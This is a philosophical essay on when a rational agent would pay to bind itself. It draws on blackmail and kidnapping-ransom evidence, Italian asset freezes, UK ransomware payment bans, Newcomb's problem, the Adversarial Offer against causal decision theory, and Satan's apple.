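Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a blackmailer, Stormy, who has learned of Donald's indiscretion. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her, his secret comes out too, and both suffer. Paying is better for him, and Stormy blackmails him because she knows this. If she knew he would expose her, she would leave him alone.

The case appears in a criticism of functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. Their theory evaluates an act by what would happen if the theory recommended it. On this theory, Donald should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who would refuse. Schwarz objects with a version where a single payment of $1 would prevent ruin and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. By then, Schwarz writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," so he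 thinks it would be insane not to pay.

Both sides can accept that known refusers attract less blackmail. They disagree about what to do once the blackmail has happened, and someone who binds himself beforehand doesn't need to settle that disagreement. But the $1 version is also a poor case for binding. Schwarz assumes that the blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely reliably, though not infallibly. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, payers always face blackmail, and the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 1% of the time. A victim who binds himself to refuse then loses $10,000 on average to save $1.

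Schwarz also describes how Donald could refuse without binding himself or adopting a new decision theory. If Donald were proud enough to prefer bringing Stormy down with him, refusing would be what he wanted most. This Donald fails the first condition of the test because, like the angry responder in bargaining, he would not accept the offer. A Donald who refuses because he follows functional decision theory fails it for the same reason.

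### Evidence on refusing to pay kidnappers

Governments that refuse to bargain with kidnappers usually argue that paying would encourage more kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this with records of kidnappings from 1978 to 2013, comparing three groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions. Their statistical model estimates when the underlying rate of kidnappings changed. They found that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period.

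In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Horner (2016) quotes Sandler's summary that each hostage recovered through a concession leads to roughly one more abduction. Americans were the most frequent victims, with 84 kidnapped since 2001, but Sandler believed the number would have been much higher if the United States had paid.

Even the largest of these effects would not justify binding in the first example. If payers face 87% more attacks than refusers, a payer's risk of 0.5 corresponds to a refuser's risk of about 0.27, which gives the refuser an expected loss of 27, against 20 for the payer. This comparison is rough because it applies estimates for groups of countries to a single victim. The gap between always paying and never paying could also be larger than the gap between these groups. Jenkins (2018) reports in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings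 of Americans?* that even in the group with a reputation for paying, kidnappers obtained concessions in only 23.8% of cases from 2001 to 2013, compared with 10.7% for American hostages. A government also has reasons to refuse that the example leaves out, such as keeping money from groups that would spend it on weapons.

Other studies find little sign that refusal deters kidnappers. Jenkins counts 356 kidnappings of Americans from 1970 to 2016 in a global terrorism database, compared with 149 of British citizens, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. The United States and the United Kingdom have the clearest policies of refusal, while France and Germany have a reputation for paying. Jenkins also reviews a 2017 study of 1,185 Western hostages by the think tank New America, which found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Research at West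 Point in 2015 on kidnappings by jihadist groups reached a similar conclusion and suggested that kidnappers often take whoever is within reach.

There may be more Americans than Germans where kidnappers operate, and these comparisons cannot show how many more of a country's citizens would have been taken under another policy. Brandt and his colleagues address the second problem more directly by estimating how concessions affect the rate of kidnapping. But their result may have other explanations too. Jenkins mentions that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. He considers the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusal prevents it, though he admits that this judgment is not firmly supported.

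The evidence that hostages suffer when governments refuse is stronger. The West Point researchers found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. Hostility to the United States probably explains part of the difference, but the gap still suggests that refusing can greatly increase the danger to a hostage whose kidnappers were not deterred.

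Jenkins gives three reasons why kidnappers may not be deterred: they may not know about the American policy, may not care about it, or may not believe it. Of the 356 kidnappings, 18 were carried out by remote tribal groups or individuals who were unlikely to understand the policy. The perpetrators of another 118 are unknown, but most seem to have been criminals who wanted cash and would not care whether a government or a family paid it. Kidnappers also had good reason not to believe the policy, since in the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon.

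The United States is therefore a weak test of binding, because its government refuses to pay but has never stopped families and employers from paying. In Argentina in the 1970s, the government also refused to give in while companies could still pay, and this seems to have led guerrillas to target company executives instead. The guerrillas' demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations does most to reduce kidnapping.

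### Freezing the family's money

Italy tried to stop families from paying ransoms. Magistrates had sometimes frozen the assets of a kidnapping victim's relatives, and a law of March 1991 required them to do so. Relatives who might well have paid now faced a restriction they had not chosen.

Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, compiled records of 688 ransom kidnappings in Italy between 1968 and 2012. Kidnappings averaged about 46 a year from 1974 to 1984 and about ten a year from 1985 to 1994, after which the crime largely disappeared. Most of the fall came before the law. Barbieri and Mete consider the freeze a weak explanation for the decline and give more weight to political pressure, tougher policing and longer prison terms. They also think it highly likely that kidnappers continued to receive ransoms after 1991, some of them from secret state funds.

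The law may have changed how kidnappers worked. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini's *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (2012) examines 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the victim survived. Its survival model estimates how likely a kidnapping is to end at each moment, given that it has lasted until then. In the basic model, the law had no significant effect on duration. Once the model allowed for a long-term trend towards longer kidnappings, the law was associated with significantly shorter ones.

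Detotto and colleagues suggest that two opposite effects explain this. Some kidnappers took what they could within a few days, before the authorities could act. In other cases, families secretly raised money through friends, which took time and may have prolonged the victim's captivity. Only about 13% of the kidnappings in the sample came after the law, so these estimates rest on few cases.

A freeze that families can evade is a poor commitment, because kidnappers can still expect money. It can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Detotto and colleagues cite Block and Tinsley's objection that laws against paying ransoms punish the victim instead of the criminal. Any deterrence benefits people who avoid being kidnapped as a result, while the harm falls on families that have already received a demand.

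### Bans on ransomware payments

The same dispute has reappeared over ransomware, software that criminals use to block access to an organisation's data or systems and demand payment to restore it. According to CPO Magazine's *UK Preparing Ban on Ransomware Payments for Public Sector and Critical Infrastructure*, restrictions on payment are common for government agencies around the world, but still fairly rare for local government and the rest of the public sector.

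The United Kingdom already bars government departments from paying ransoms, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's plans to tackle ransomware*, and in January 2025 it opened a consultation on extending the ban. Nearly three quarters of respondents to the consultation supported the ban. The government then announced that it intended the ban to cover all public bodies, including the National Health Service, councils and schools, along with operators of critical national infrastructure. Other businesses could still pay, but would have to notify the government first. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the plans also include mandatory reporting of certain attacks.

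Goodwin's *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (2026) describes the wider ban as still a proposal in February 2026, so it has no measured effect yet. The government hopes that attackers will lose interest in organisations that cannot pay. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* calls this assumption untested, although many central departments already cannot pay.

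Under the break-even rule, a test of the ban would have to measure the share of attacks it prevents. If a hospital could end an attack by paying a ransom worth a tenth of the damage from a long outage, the ban would have to prevent more than 90% of attacks on the hospital to leave it better off. To be deterred, attackers would also have to know which organisations the ban covers. They might then turn to those it does not cover, a risk that Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom?* raises for private companies.

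### Binding oneself and binding everyone

Someone may support a ban on payments without wanting to be bound themselves. For example, suppose a company wants a measure that would cost each of 101 voters $100. It needs a majority, and it offers each voter $5 for a yes vote.

A voter's choice affects the result only if the other 100 split evenly. If she thinks the chance of this is below 5%, she does best to take the $5. If everyone reasons this way, the measure passes and each voter ends up $95 worse off. Each would therefore pay up to $95 for a law that stopped all of them from selling their votes.

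But no voter would pay to bind only herself. The other 100 would still sell their votes, the measure would still pass, and she would lose $100 instead of $95. She wants the others to be unable to accept. Ideally, the law would exempt her, so that the measure failed and she kept the $5. She would accept the offer, and her ranking of outcomes never changes, but she fails the second condition of the test because she would not pay to remove her own option. If the measure needed all 101 votes, she would fail the first condition instead. She would expect the others to accept and know that her refusal alone could save her $95, so she would turn down the bribe without being bound.

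Organisations facing ransomware are in the voters' position if attackers cannot tell which of them would pay. Suppose there are 100 similar firms, and each faces the same probability of attack: 0.05 if none of them would pay, rising steadily to 0.5 if all of them would. As before, paying costs 40 and refusing costs 100. These are one firm's expected losses:

| | This firm can pay | This firm is bound |
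|---|---|---|
| The other 99 can pay | 20 | 49.6 |
| The other 99 are bound | 2.2 | 5 |

A ban on all 100 firms reduces this firm's expected loss from 20 to 5, so the firm has reason to support one. But it does better if it can still pay, whatever the other firms do. A firm that could show attackers that it was itself unable to pay would be in the same position as the single victim, and would have reason to bind itself if doing so brought its own risk of attack below 0.2.

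## A purchase from a seller who predicts the buyer

In bargaining and kidnapping, binding helps the agent because the other party learns of it in time to act differently. In other cases, the other party might act on a prediction of what the agent will do. If the predictor has not yet made the prediction, binding can influence it, and the case resembles the earlier ones. If the predictor has already acted, binding can change only the agent's own later choice, but some agents would still pay for it.

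Which agents would do so depends on how they interpret "the probability of an outcome given an act" when they calculate expected utility.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

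| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that, once learned to be performed, gives the highest expected utility. If *K* stands for a possible state of the world that the agent cannot affect, such as a full opaque box, the value of an act *a* is

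V(*a*) = sum over all *K* of P(*K* given *a*) × u(*a* in *K*)

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent does. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 plus a 1% chance of $1,000,000, or $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act expected to cause the best results, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probabilities in the calculation may depend on the act causally, but not merely as evidence. Since the act does not affect *K*, the formula uses the plain probability of *K*:

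U(*a*) = sum over all *K* of P(*K*) × u(*a* in *K*)

If the agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability *p*, that box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more. This is true for every *p*, so a CDT agent takes both.

The two rules disagree once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, because EDT then favours taking one box. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes how a real predictor could achieve this accuracy by sorting people into categories and checking how often earlier participants in each category took one box. Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes from such a predictor.

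### Binding before the prediction

Suppose a CDT agent hears about the boxes a day before the predictor studies the agent. It knows that if left free it will take both boxes, and can expect $11,000. If it binds itself to take one box, and the predictor is just as accurate about bound agents, it can expect $990,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 to be bound. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, a CDT agent that is still free takes both.

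This case passes the three-part test if we treat the $1,000 in the transparent box as the offer. The agent would accept it, would pay beforehand to be unable to accept it, and always prefers more money. An EDT agent would leave the $1,000 anyway, so it fails the first condition and has no reason to bind itself here.

But the CDT agent binds itself for the same reason as the responder in the ultimatum game. Its commitment causes the predictor to fill the box, just as the responder's causes the proposer to offer more. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that most decision theorists do not count this change of behaviour against CDT. The agent can influence the contents of the opaque box before the prediction but not afterwards.

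### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer devised the Adversarial Offer to show a CDT agent giving money away when it could walk away without losing anything. Newcomb's problem does not directly provide such a case, because a CDT agent that expects the opaque box to be empty will not pay more than $1,000 to play.

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75. The buyer has no coin or other randomising device that she cannot predict.

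| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys nothing | $3 | $3 |

Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the probabilities that the buyer gives to these three predictions before he decides. Box 1 contains money if the seller predicted that he would buy box 2 or nothing, so its probability of being full is *p*₂ + *p*₀. For box 2 the probability is *p*₁ + *p*₀. Together these add up to

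*p*₁ + *p*₂ + 2*p*₀ = 1 + *p*₀

The two boxes' probabilities of containing $3 add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more. A CDT agent holds these probabilities fixed when deciding whether to buy, because buying a box cannot change what is in it. It therefore expects a net gain of at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying at least one of the boxes, so it buys one.

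Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller expected him to buy box 1, a 30% chance that she expected him to buy box 2, and a 10% chance that she expected him to buy neither. He then thinks box 1 has a 40% chance of being full and box 2 a 70% chance, so buying box 2 looks worth 0.7 × $3 − $1 = $1.10.

But whichever box the buyer chooses, there is a 0.75 probability that the seller predicted the purchase and left that box empty. The expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of $0.25. The buyer can work this out too, and once he has paid, he takes his own purchase into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably worth less than he paid.

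An EDT agent makes this calculation before paying, so it buys nothing. The seller probably expected this, so both boxes are probably full. A defender of CDT can complain that the EDT agent turns down a good purchase, much as it leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, but the agent loses no money to the seller.

### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will not offer him the boxes if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to a particular choice on Tuesday.

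A CDT agent pays $0.20 on Monday to opt out. It expects that it would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, although it may not know which, and that the box would be empty with probability 0.75. Going ahead is therefore worth −$0.25, which is worse than losing $0.20. The agent is certain to lose $0.20, when it could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, explains why the same purchase has different values on the two days. A CDT agent ignores what an act would be evidence for only when the act is one of its present options. It treats its own future acts like any other events, and takes into account everything they would be evidence for. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, thinks this difference causes the problem, because CDT wrongly gives agents a special perspective on their own acts,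 from which they ignore evidence that any observer would use.

The gap can appear even within a single day. Suppose someone offered the buyer a contract on Monday that settled which box he would buy. Signing it would be a present act that could not affect the boxes, so a CDT agent would value a contract for at least one of the boxes at $0.50 or more. Yet that same day, the agent values the purchase it expects to make on Tuesday at −$0.25.

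The opt-out is a purer case of paying to lose an option than Newcomb's problem, where the payment influences what the predictor puts in the box. Here the seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so nothing the buyer does on Monday can change her prediction or the money inside. His $0.20 only prevents him from doing on Tuesday what he will then want to do. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem can point to the moment when it lost its influence over the box, whereas no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday.

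The buyer passes the three-part test because he prefers more money to less throughout. He fails the stricter reading of "unchanged preferences", which also requires a fixed ranking of later acts, because on Monday he prefers to buy nothing on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes he prefers to buy. The proof that binding is worthless assumed that the agent would compute the same expected utility for each option when he reached the choice as he had in advance. The buyer's expected utilities change, although he has learned nothing new about the boxes.

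The problem comes from using CDT on Tuesday, not from using it on Monday. An agent that used EDT on Monday but knew it would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay the $0.20.

### How good the prediction must be

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller only needs to predict the buyer better than chance, provided she adjusts the prize, so the example doesn't depend on anyone being able to predict a careful buyer 75% of the time.

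Suppose the seller knows that the buyer will take one of the two boxes, and she can guess which with probability 1/2 + *e*. She leaves that box empty and puts a prize of *X* in the other. The buyer thinks at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing the prize, so a CDT agent buys if *X*/2 is greater than the $1 price. The box he buys contains the prize with probability 1/2 − *e*, so the seller profits on average if (1/2 − *e*) × *X* is less than $1. Both conditions hold when *X* is between $2 and $2/(1 − 2*e*).

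At 60% accuracy, *e* is 0.1 and the prize can be anything between $2 and $2.50. If the prize is $2.25, a CDT agent values its purchase at $0.125 or more but loses $0.10 on average. At 51% accuracy, the prize must be between $2 and about $2.04, and a prize of $2.02 earns the seller about a cent per sale.

Most people are at least this predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, which has a similar structure, people tend to follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

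If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can run the code to predict exactly what the buyer will do. The Adversarial Offer then guarantees the buyer a loss even without the opt-out. Someone who insists that a true follower of CDT must be unpredictable would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

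### Tossing a coin

A buyer with a coin that the seller cannot predict could use it to choose the box. The box would then be full at least half the time, and he would gain $0.50 or more on average. But CDT never gives him a positive reason to toss, because the value of tossing is the average of the values of the two boxes and so cannot exceed the value of the better one. If the boxes look equally good to him, he may toss, but he may also settle the tie predictably, for example by always taking box 1.

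The seller can also discourage tossing. Suppose she watches the buyer and empties both boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing now causes him to lose his dollar, so a CDT agent does not toss, and the original argument applies again. If she instead left both boxes empty from the start because she had predicted a toss, the buyer might suspect this and keep his dollar.

Neal's 2026 paper offers a different defence, which is that CDT reasoning itself can make a person unpredictable. Neal develops it for the Newcomb insurance problem, which Ahmed devised. The opaque box contains $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the participant must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. These are the total payoffs:

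| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is more than 75% accurate, anyone who has already chosen should bet that it was right. Whatever the predictor expected, "take both, bet wrong" pays $50 more than "take one, bet right", and "take one, bet wrong" pays $50 more than "take both, bet right". So a CDT agent that chose a whole plan at the start would plan to bet "wrong", but would then bet "right" if nothing held it to the plan.

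In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz explains how Ahmed uses such cases. The simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that one shouldn't choose an act one knows is worse than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts.

Neal asks which of the plans that end in "wrong" a CDT agent would choose. The more the agent leans towards taking one box, the more likely it thinks it is that the predictor expected this, so taking both looks better. Leaning towards both has the opposite effect. Neal imagines a participant who can press a button to switch a tentative choice until a hidden timer runs out. The participant keeps pressing, so the final choice depends on exactly when that happens. Banning randomisation would then amount to banning CDT. Neal also thinks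 predicting such a person, even with 80% accuracy, would require a detailed simulation of their thoughts.

Neal suggests that the same argument might apply to the Adversarial Offer, but leaves this open. One reason to doubt it is that Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer compares the boxes once, using his initial beliefs, and never enters the cycle. Even a buyer who does vacillate may have habits that let a seller predict him slightly better than chance, and a deterministic program's code determines where it will stop.

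Neal thinks a predictor's detailed simulation of a participant might be conscious, in which case the participant could not tell whether they were the person or the simulation. Taking one box might then cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, so CDT would recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. This argument does not apply if the predictor only notices patterns in people's behaviour.

### Choices that survive being made

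Ratificationism modifies CDT by requiring a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent knows they will make it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable choice, because it looks $1,000 better than taking just the opaque box, whatever the agent believes that box contains.

In the Adversarial Offer, none of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he knows that he will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If he knows that he will buy nothing, he concludes that both boxes are probably full and wants to buy one. If he can toss a coin that the seller cannot predict, buying each box with a 50% chance is ratifiable and earns him money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, tossing is not ratifiable either, because a buyer who knew that he would toss would rather keep his dollar.

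Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, prefers a version of CDT that requires a choice to maximise expected utility at the moment the agent makes it. No definite choice on Tuesday does this, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average, so he has no reason to pay the $0.20 on Monday and does better than an EDT agent, which earns nothing.

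If the seller can foresee the buyer's final choice, Schwarz finds no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. One could say that buying nothing is then better, which would make the opt-out pointless, or that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On the second view, Schwarz accepts that a buyer who expects to buy a box on Tuesday should pay on Monday to prevent the purchase.

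On this last view, the buyer pays to guard against an act that his theory does not recommend. The opt-out is then less damaging to CDT, but it is also a weaker example of a rational agent binding itself against its own rational choice. The buyer who follows the orthodox rule, judging the boxes by his beliefs before deliberating, is still a full example. Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right.

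### More cautious forms of CDT

Solomon uses risk aversion to defend CDT. He focuses on the Frustrater, a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells that adds a safe option. An envelope contains $40, and two boxes contain $100 between them. If the predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, all $100 is in the other. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, each box contains $50. The boxes average $50 whatever the predictor expected, so an ordinary CDT agent always prefers one of them to the envelope.

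Spencer later added a preliminary choice much like the opt-out. The agent can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and face the Frustrater. An ordinary CDT agent expects that in Room 2 it would take a box and find little or nothing in it. It therefore takes the $35, although it could enter Room 2 and leave with $40.

Solomon uses a rule by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. In his example the agent squares that chance. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected it to take the envelope and a 25% chance for each box, it values either box at $31.25. It prefers the envelope, so it has no reason to avoid Room 2.

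The same rule protects the buyer only to a limited extent in the Adversarial Offer. If he thinks each box has a 50% chance of being full, he values a purchase at −$1 + (0.5)² × $3 = −$0.25, and declines. But as he becomes sure that he will decline, he also becomes sure that the boxes are full, and buying looks attractive again. A seller who predicts more accurately can also offer a larger prize. With 90% accuracy and a prize of $5, at least one purchase is worth $0.25 or more to the risk-averse buyer, but he loses $0.50 on average by making it.

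Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss another cautious rule that works better. A buyer who cannot settle on one set of probabilities may consider several, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If he judges each purchase by the probabilities least favourable to it, he buys neither box. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where doing so is better whatever the probabilities. However, a buyer who follows this rule no longer maximises expected utility in the ordinary sense.

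### Is the loss acceptable?

A defender of CDT may accept the argument but deny that it matters, because perhaps decision theories shouldn't be judged by such strange cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's merits. They also want a theory that works well for predictable agents, including computer programs.

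Another response is that a series of choices can end in a certain loss without any of them being irrational. A Dutch book is a set of bets or trades that guarantees a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility rely on Dutch books. They think it would be odd to accept those arguments and ignore this one, though they admit it is unclear how much one can conclude from choices spread over time. Someone who set such choices aside would still have to explain the expected loss of $0.25 in the single-choice version.

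In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow defends a predictable loss in a related case. A predictor guesses which of three boxes, A, B or C, an agent will end up with, and is right 80% of the time. The predicted box is empty, the next one in the order A, B, C, A contains $100, and the one after that contains a bill for $100. The agent names a box, say A, and an assistant then offers B in exchange for A and $60. C is no longer available.

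A CDT agent that starts with A pays to switch to B. Let *a* be the probability it gives to ending up with A. Keeping A is worth 70*a* − 70 dollars, and switching to B is worth 70*a* − 60 after the fee, so switching is $10 better whatever *a* is. But whichever box the agent ends up with has an 80% chance of being empty, a 10% chance of containing $100 and a 10% chance of containing a bill for $100. The box is worth nothing on average, so the agent loses an average of $60 by paying for a box it could have named at the start. It would also pay if it had started with B or C.

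Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act rationally ruin a shared resource. The agent's earlier and later selves are like separate people who cannot coordinate, and only an agent that could bind its later self would avoid the loss. Schwarz disagrees, because both selves want the same thing, the largest total payoff. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the set-up favours people who don't follow CDT.

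Schwarz also doubts that the agent would want to be bound. In his version, the predictor has also predicted whether the agent will switch, and has filled the boxes so that switching is better either way. Deciding in advance cannot change that prediction, so by CDT the agent should still choose to switch. If he is right, this agent accepts a losing trade but fails the second condition of the three-part test.

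### When an EDT agent would bind itself

Similar cases arise for EDT. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. An EDT agent that sees $1,000,000 in one and $1,000 in the other takes both, because its choice is no longer evidence about their contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer note, however, that the agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box before it looks. Even if the predictor has already filled the boxes, the commitment is evidence that the million is there, which under EDT is a reason to commit.

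Gallow describes a case in which an EDT agent pays to avoid information. The case has two closed boxes, L and M, and a predictor that is right 90% of the time.

| | Predictor expected L | Predictor expected M |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes L | $100 | $0 |
| Agent takes M | $110 | $10 |

The agent is choosing for a poor orphan called Oliver. By EDT, taking L is worth 0.9 × $100 = $90 and taking M is worth 0.1 × $110 + 0.9 × $10 = $20, so the agent intends to take L. Oliver has looked inside the boxes and begs for M. He would do so whatever he had seen, because M always contains $10 more than L.

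The organisers now offer to let Oliver say exactly what is in the boxes. If he does, the agent will take M, since its choice will no longer be evidence about the contents. Before hearing him, the agent values that outcome at $20. The organisers add that they will take $60 from Oliver if the agent refuses to listen. Refusing is then worth $90 − $60 = $30, which is still more than $20, so the agent refuses and lets them take the money.

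The agent would pay any price below $70 to avoid listening to Oliver. It would also pay up to $70 to bind itself to take L, which would let it hear Oliver out without changing its choice. This meets the three-part test, with M's extra $10 as the offer. The agent would accept the offer after hearing Oliver, would pay beforehand to be unable to accept it, and always prefers Oliver to have more money. As with the opt-out, its payment cannot change the prediction.

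Gallow thinks no rational agent would behave this way. The EDT agent pays to avoid hearing the information, even though it knows that the information is accurate and that M is better for Oliver. Whatever the predictor expected, Oliver ends up $70 worse off than if the agent had listened and taken M. A CDT agent takes M from the start and has no reason to avoid the information.

An EDT agent can reply that agents who refuse to listen leave their Olivers with $30 on average, and those who listen leave them with only $20. But a CDT agent can defend the opt-out in the same way, since paying $0.20 is better than losing $0.25. Each pays because it would not carry out a better plan. The buyer could refuse both offers and lose nothing, and Oliver's guardian could listen, take L anyway and expect $90.

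Philosophers dispute whether EDT agents also end up poorer than CDT agents when both have the same opportunities. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, presents a case in which he believes they do. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* that the example could describe four different problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, offers a further case against EDT, but observes that for almost any two theories there is some situation in which one does better on average.

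CDT agents sometimes turn down free information too. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (2023) examines cases where looking is evidence about something it doesn't cause. Both ordinary CDT and EDT may then forbid an agent to look, while a minimal form of ratificationism does better under plausible assumptions.

The conflict between earlier and later choices may not be limited to CDT and EDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) shows that, under the assumptions about belief that make these two theories inconsistent over time, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is inconsistent in a similar way.

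## A series of small offers: Satan's apple and the self-torturer

A series of small offers may give an agent reason to bind itself if each offer is worth accepting but accepting them all would be a disaster. The agent can have this reason even if nobody bargains with it, threatens it or predicts what it will do.

### An apple in infinitely many pieces

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes a case called Satan's apple. In Meacham's numerical version, Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts one of the halves in half, and continues without end. After a minute he offers Eve the first piece, 30 seconds later the second, 15 seconds after that the third, and so on, so he has offered her every piece by the end of two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. If she accepts infinitely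 many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden, which is a loss of 10 for her.

The whole apple is worth 1, so taking all of it leaves Eve at 1 − 10 = −9. Taking nothing leaves her at 0, and taking only the first ten pieces leaves her at about 0.999.

Now consider the first piece alone. Let *F* be the value of all the other pieces that she will accept.

| | She accepts finitely many others | She accepts infinitely many others |
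|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first piece | *F* + 1/2 | *F* + 1/2 − 10 |
| Refuses the first piece | *F* | *F* − 10 |

One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so taking the first piece cannot change whether Eve is expelled. Accepting it is better by 1/2 in both columns. Accepting therefore dominates refusing, which means it is better whatever else happens. The same is true of the second piece and every piece after it, so Eve accepts them all and ends up with −9.

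She can work this out before the first offer. A lock that stopped her from taking any piece after the tenth would leave her with 0.999 instead of −9, so she would pay almost 10 for it. The case passes the three-part test because she would accept the pieces if she were free to, she would pay beforehand to be prevented from accepting them, and her preferences never change.

Satan's apple also fits the stricter reading of "unchanged preferences". Before the offers begin, Eve thinks it better to accept piece 37 than to refuse it, whatever she does about the others, and she still thinks so when it is offered. A lock on piece 37 alone, or on any finite number of pieces, would lose her some apple without any benefit, because she would still take infinitely many of the rest.

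The proof that binding is worthless started with the last choices in the tree and improved the agent's plan one choice at a time. Eve's tree has no last choice. She can improve any plan that refuses a piece by accepting that piece, but making infinitely many of these improvements can turn a plan worth nearly 1 into one worth −9.

### Deciding all at once or piece by piece

Suppose first that Eve must decide all at once which pieces to take. Satan argues that because taking each piece is better whatever else she takes, she must choose a set that includes every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this inference works only when the number of options is finite. They imagine someone dressing for a party who owns green trousers that improve every possible outfit. If there are finitely many outfits, at least one is the best, and it must include the green trousers, because otherwise swapping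 them in would make it better.

Eve has no best set of pieces. Taking nothing is better than taking infinitely many, and she can improve any finite set by adding another piece. She is therefore not required to choose a set that includes the first piece, or any other particular piece.

She still has to choose something. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that she rank her options instead of looking for a best one, and take some very large finite number of pieces. Meacham uses a rule that permits any choice close enough to the upper limit of what the agent could get. The limit here is 1, and the first ten pieces bring her within a thousandth of it, so deciding about all the pieces at once causes her no serious trouble.

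If she decides piece by piece, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself. If she can, she may commit herself at the start to the first million pieces and no others, which puts her in the same position as someone who decides all at once. If she can't, the answer depends on whether she believes that her present choice influences her later ones.

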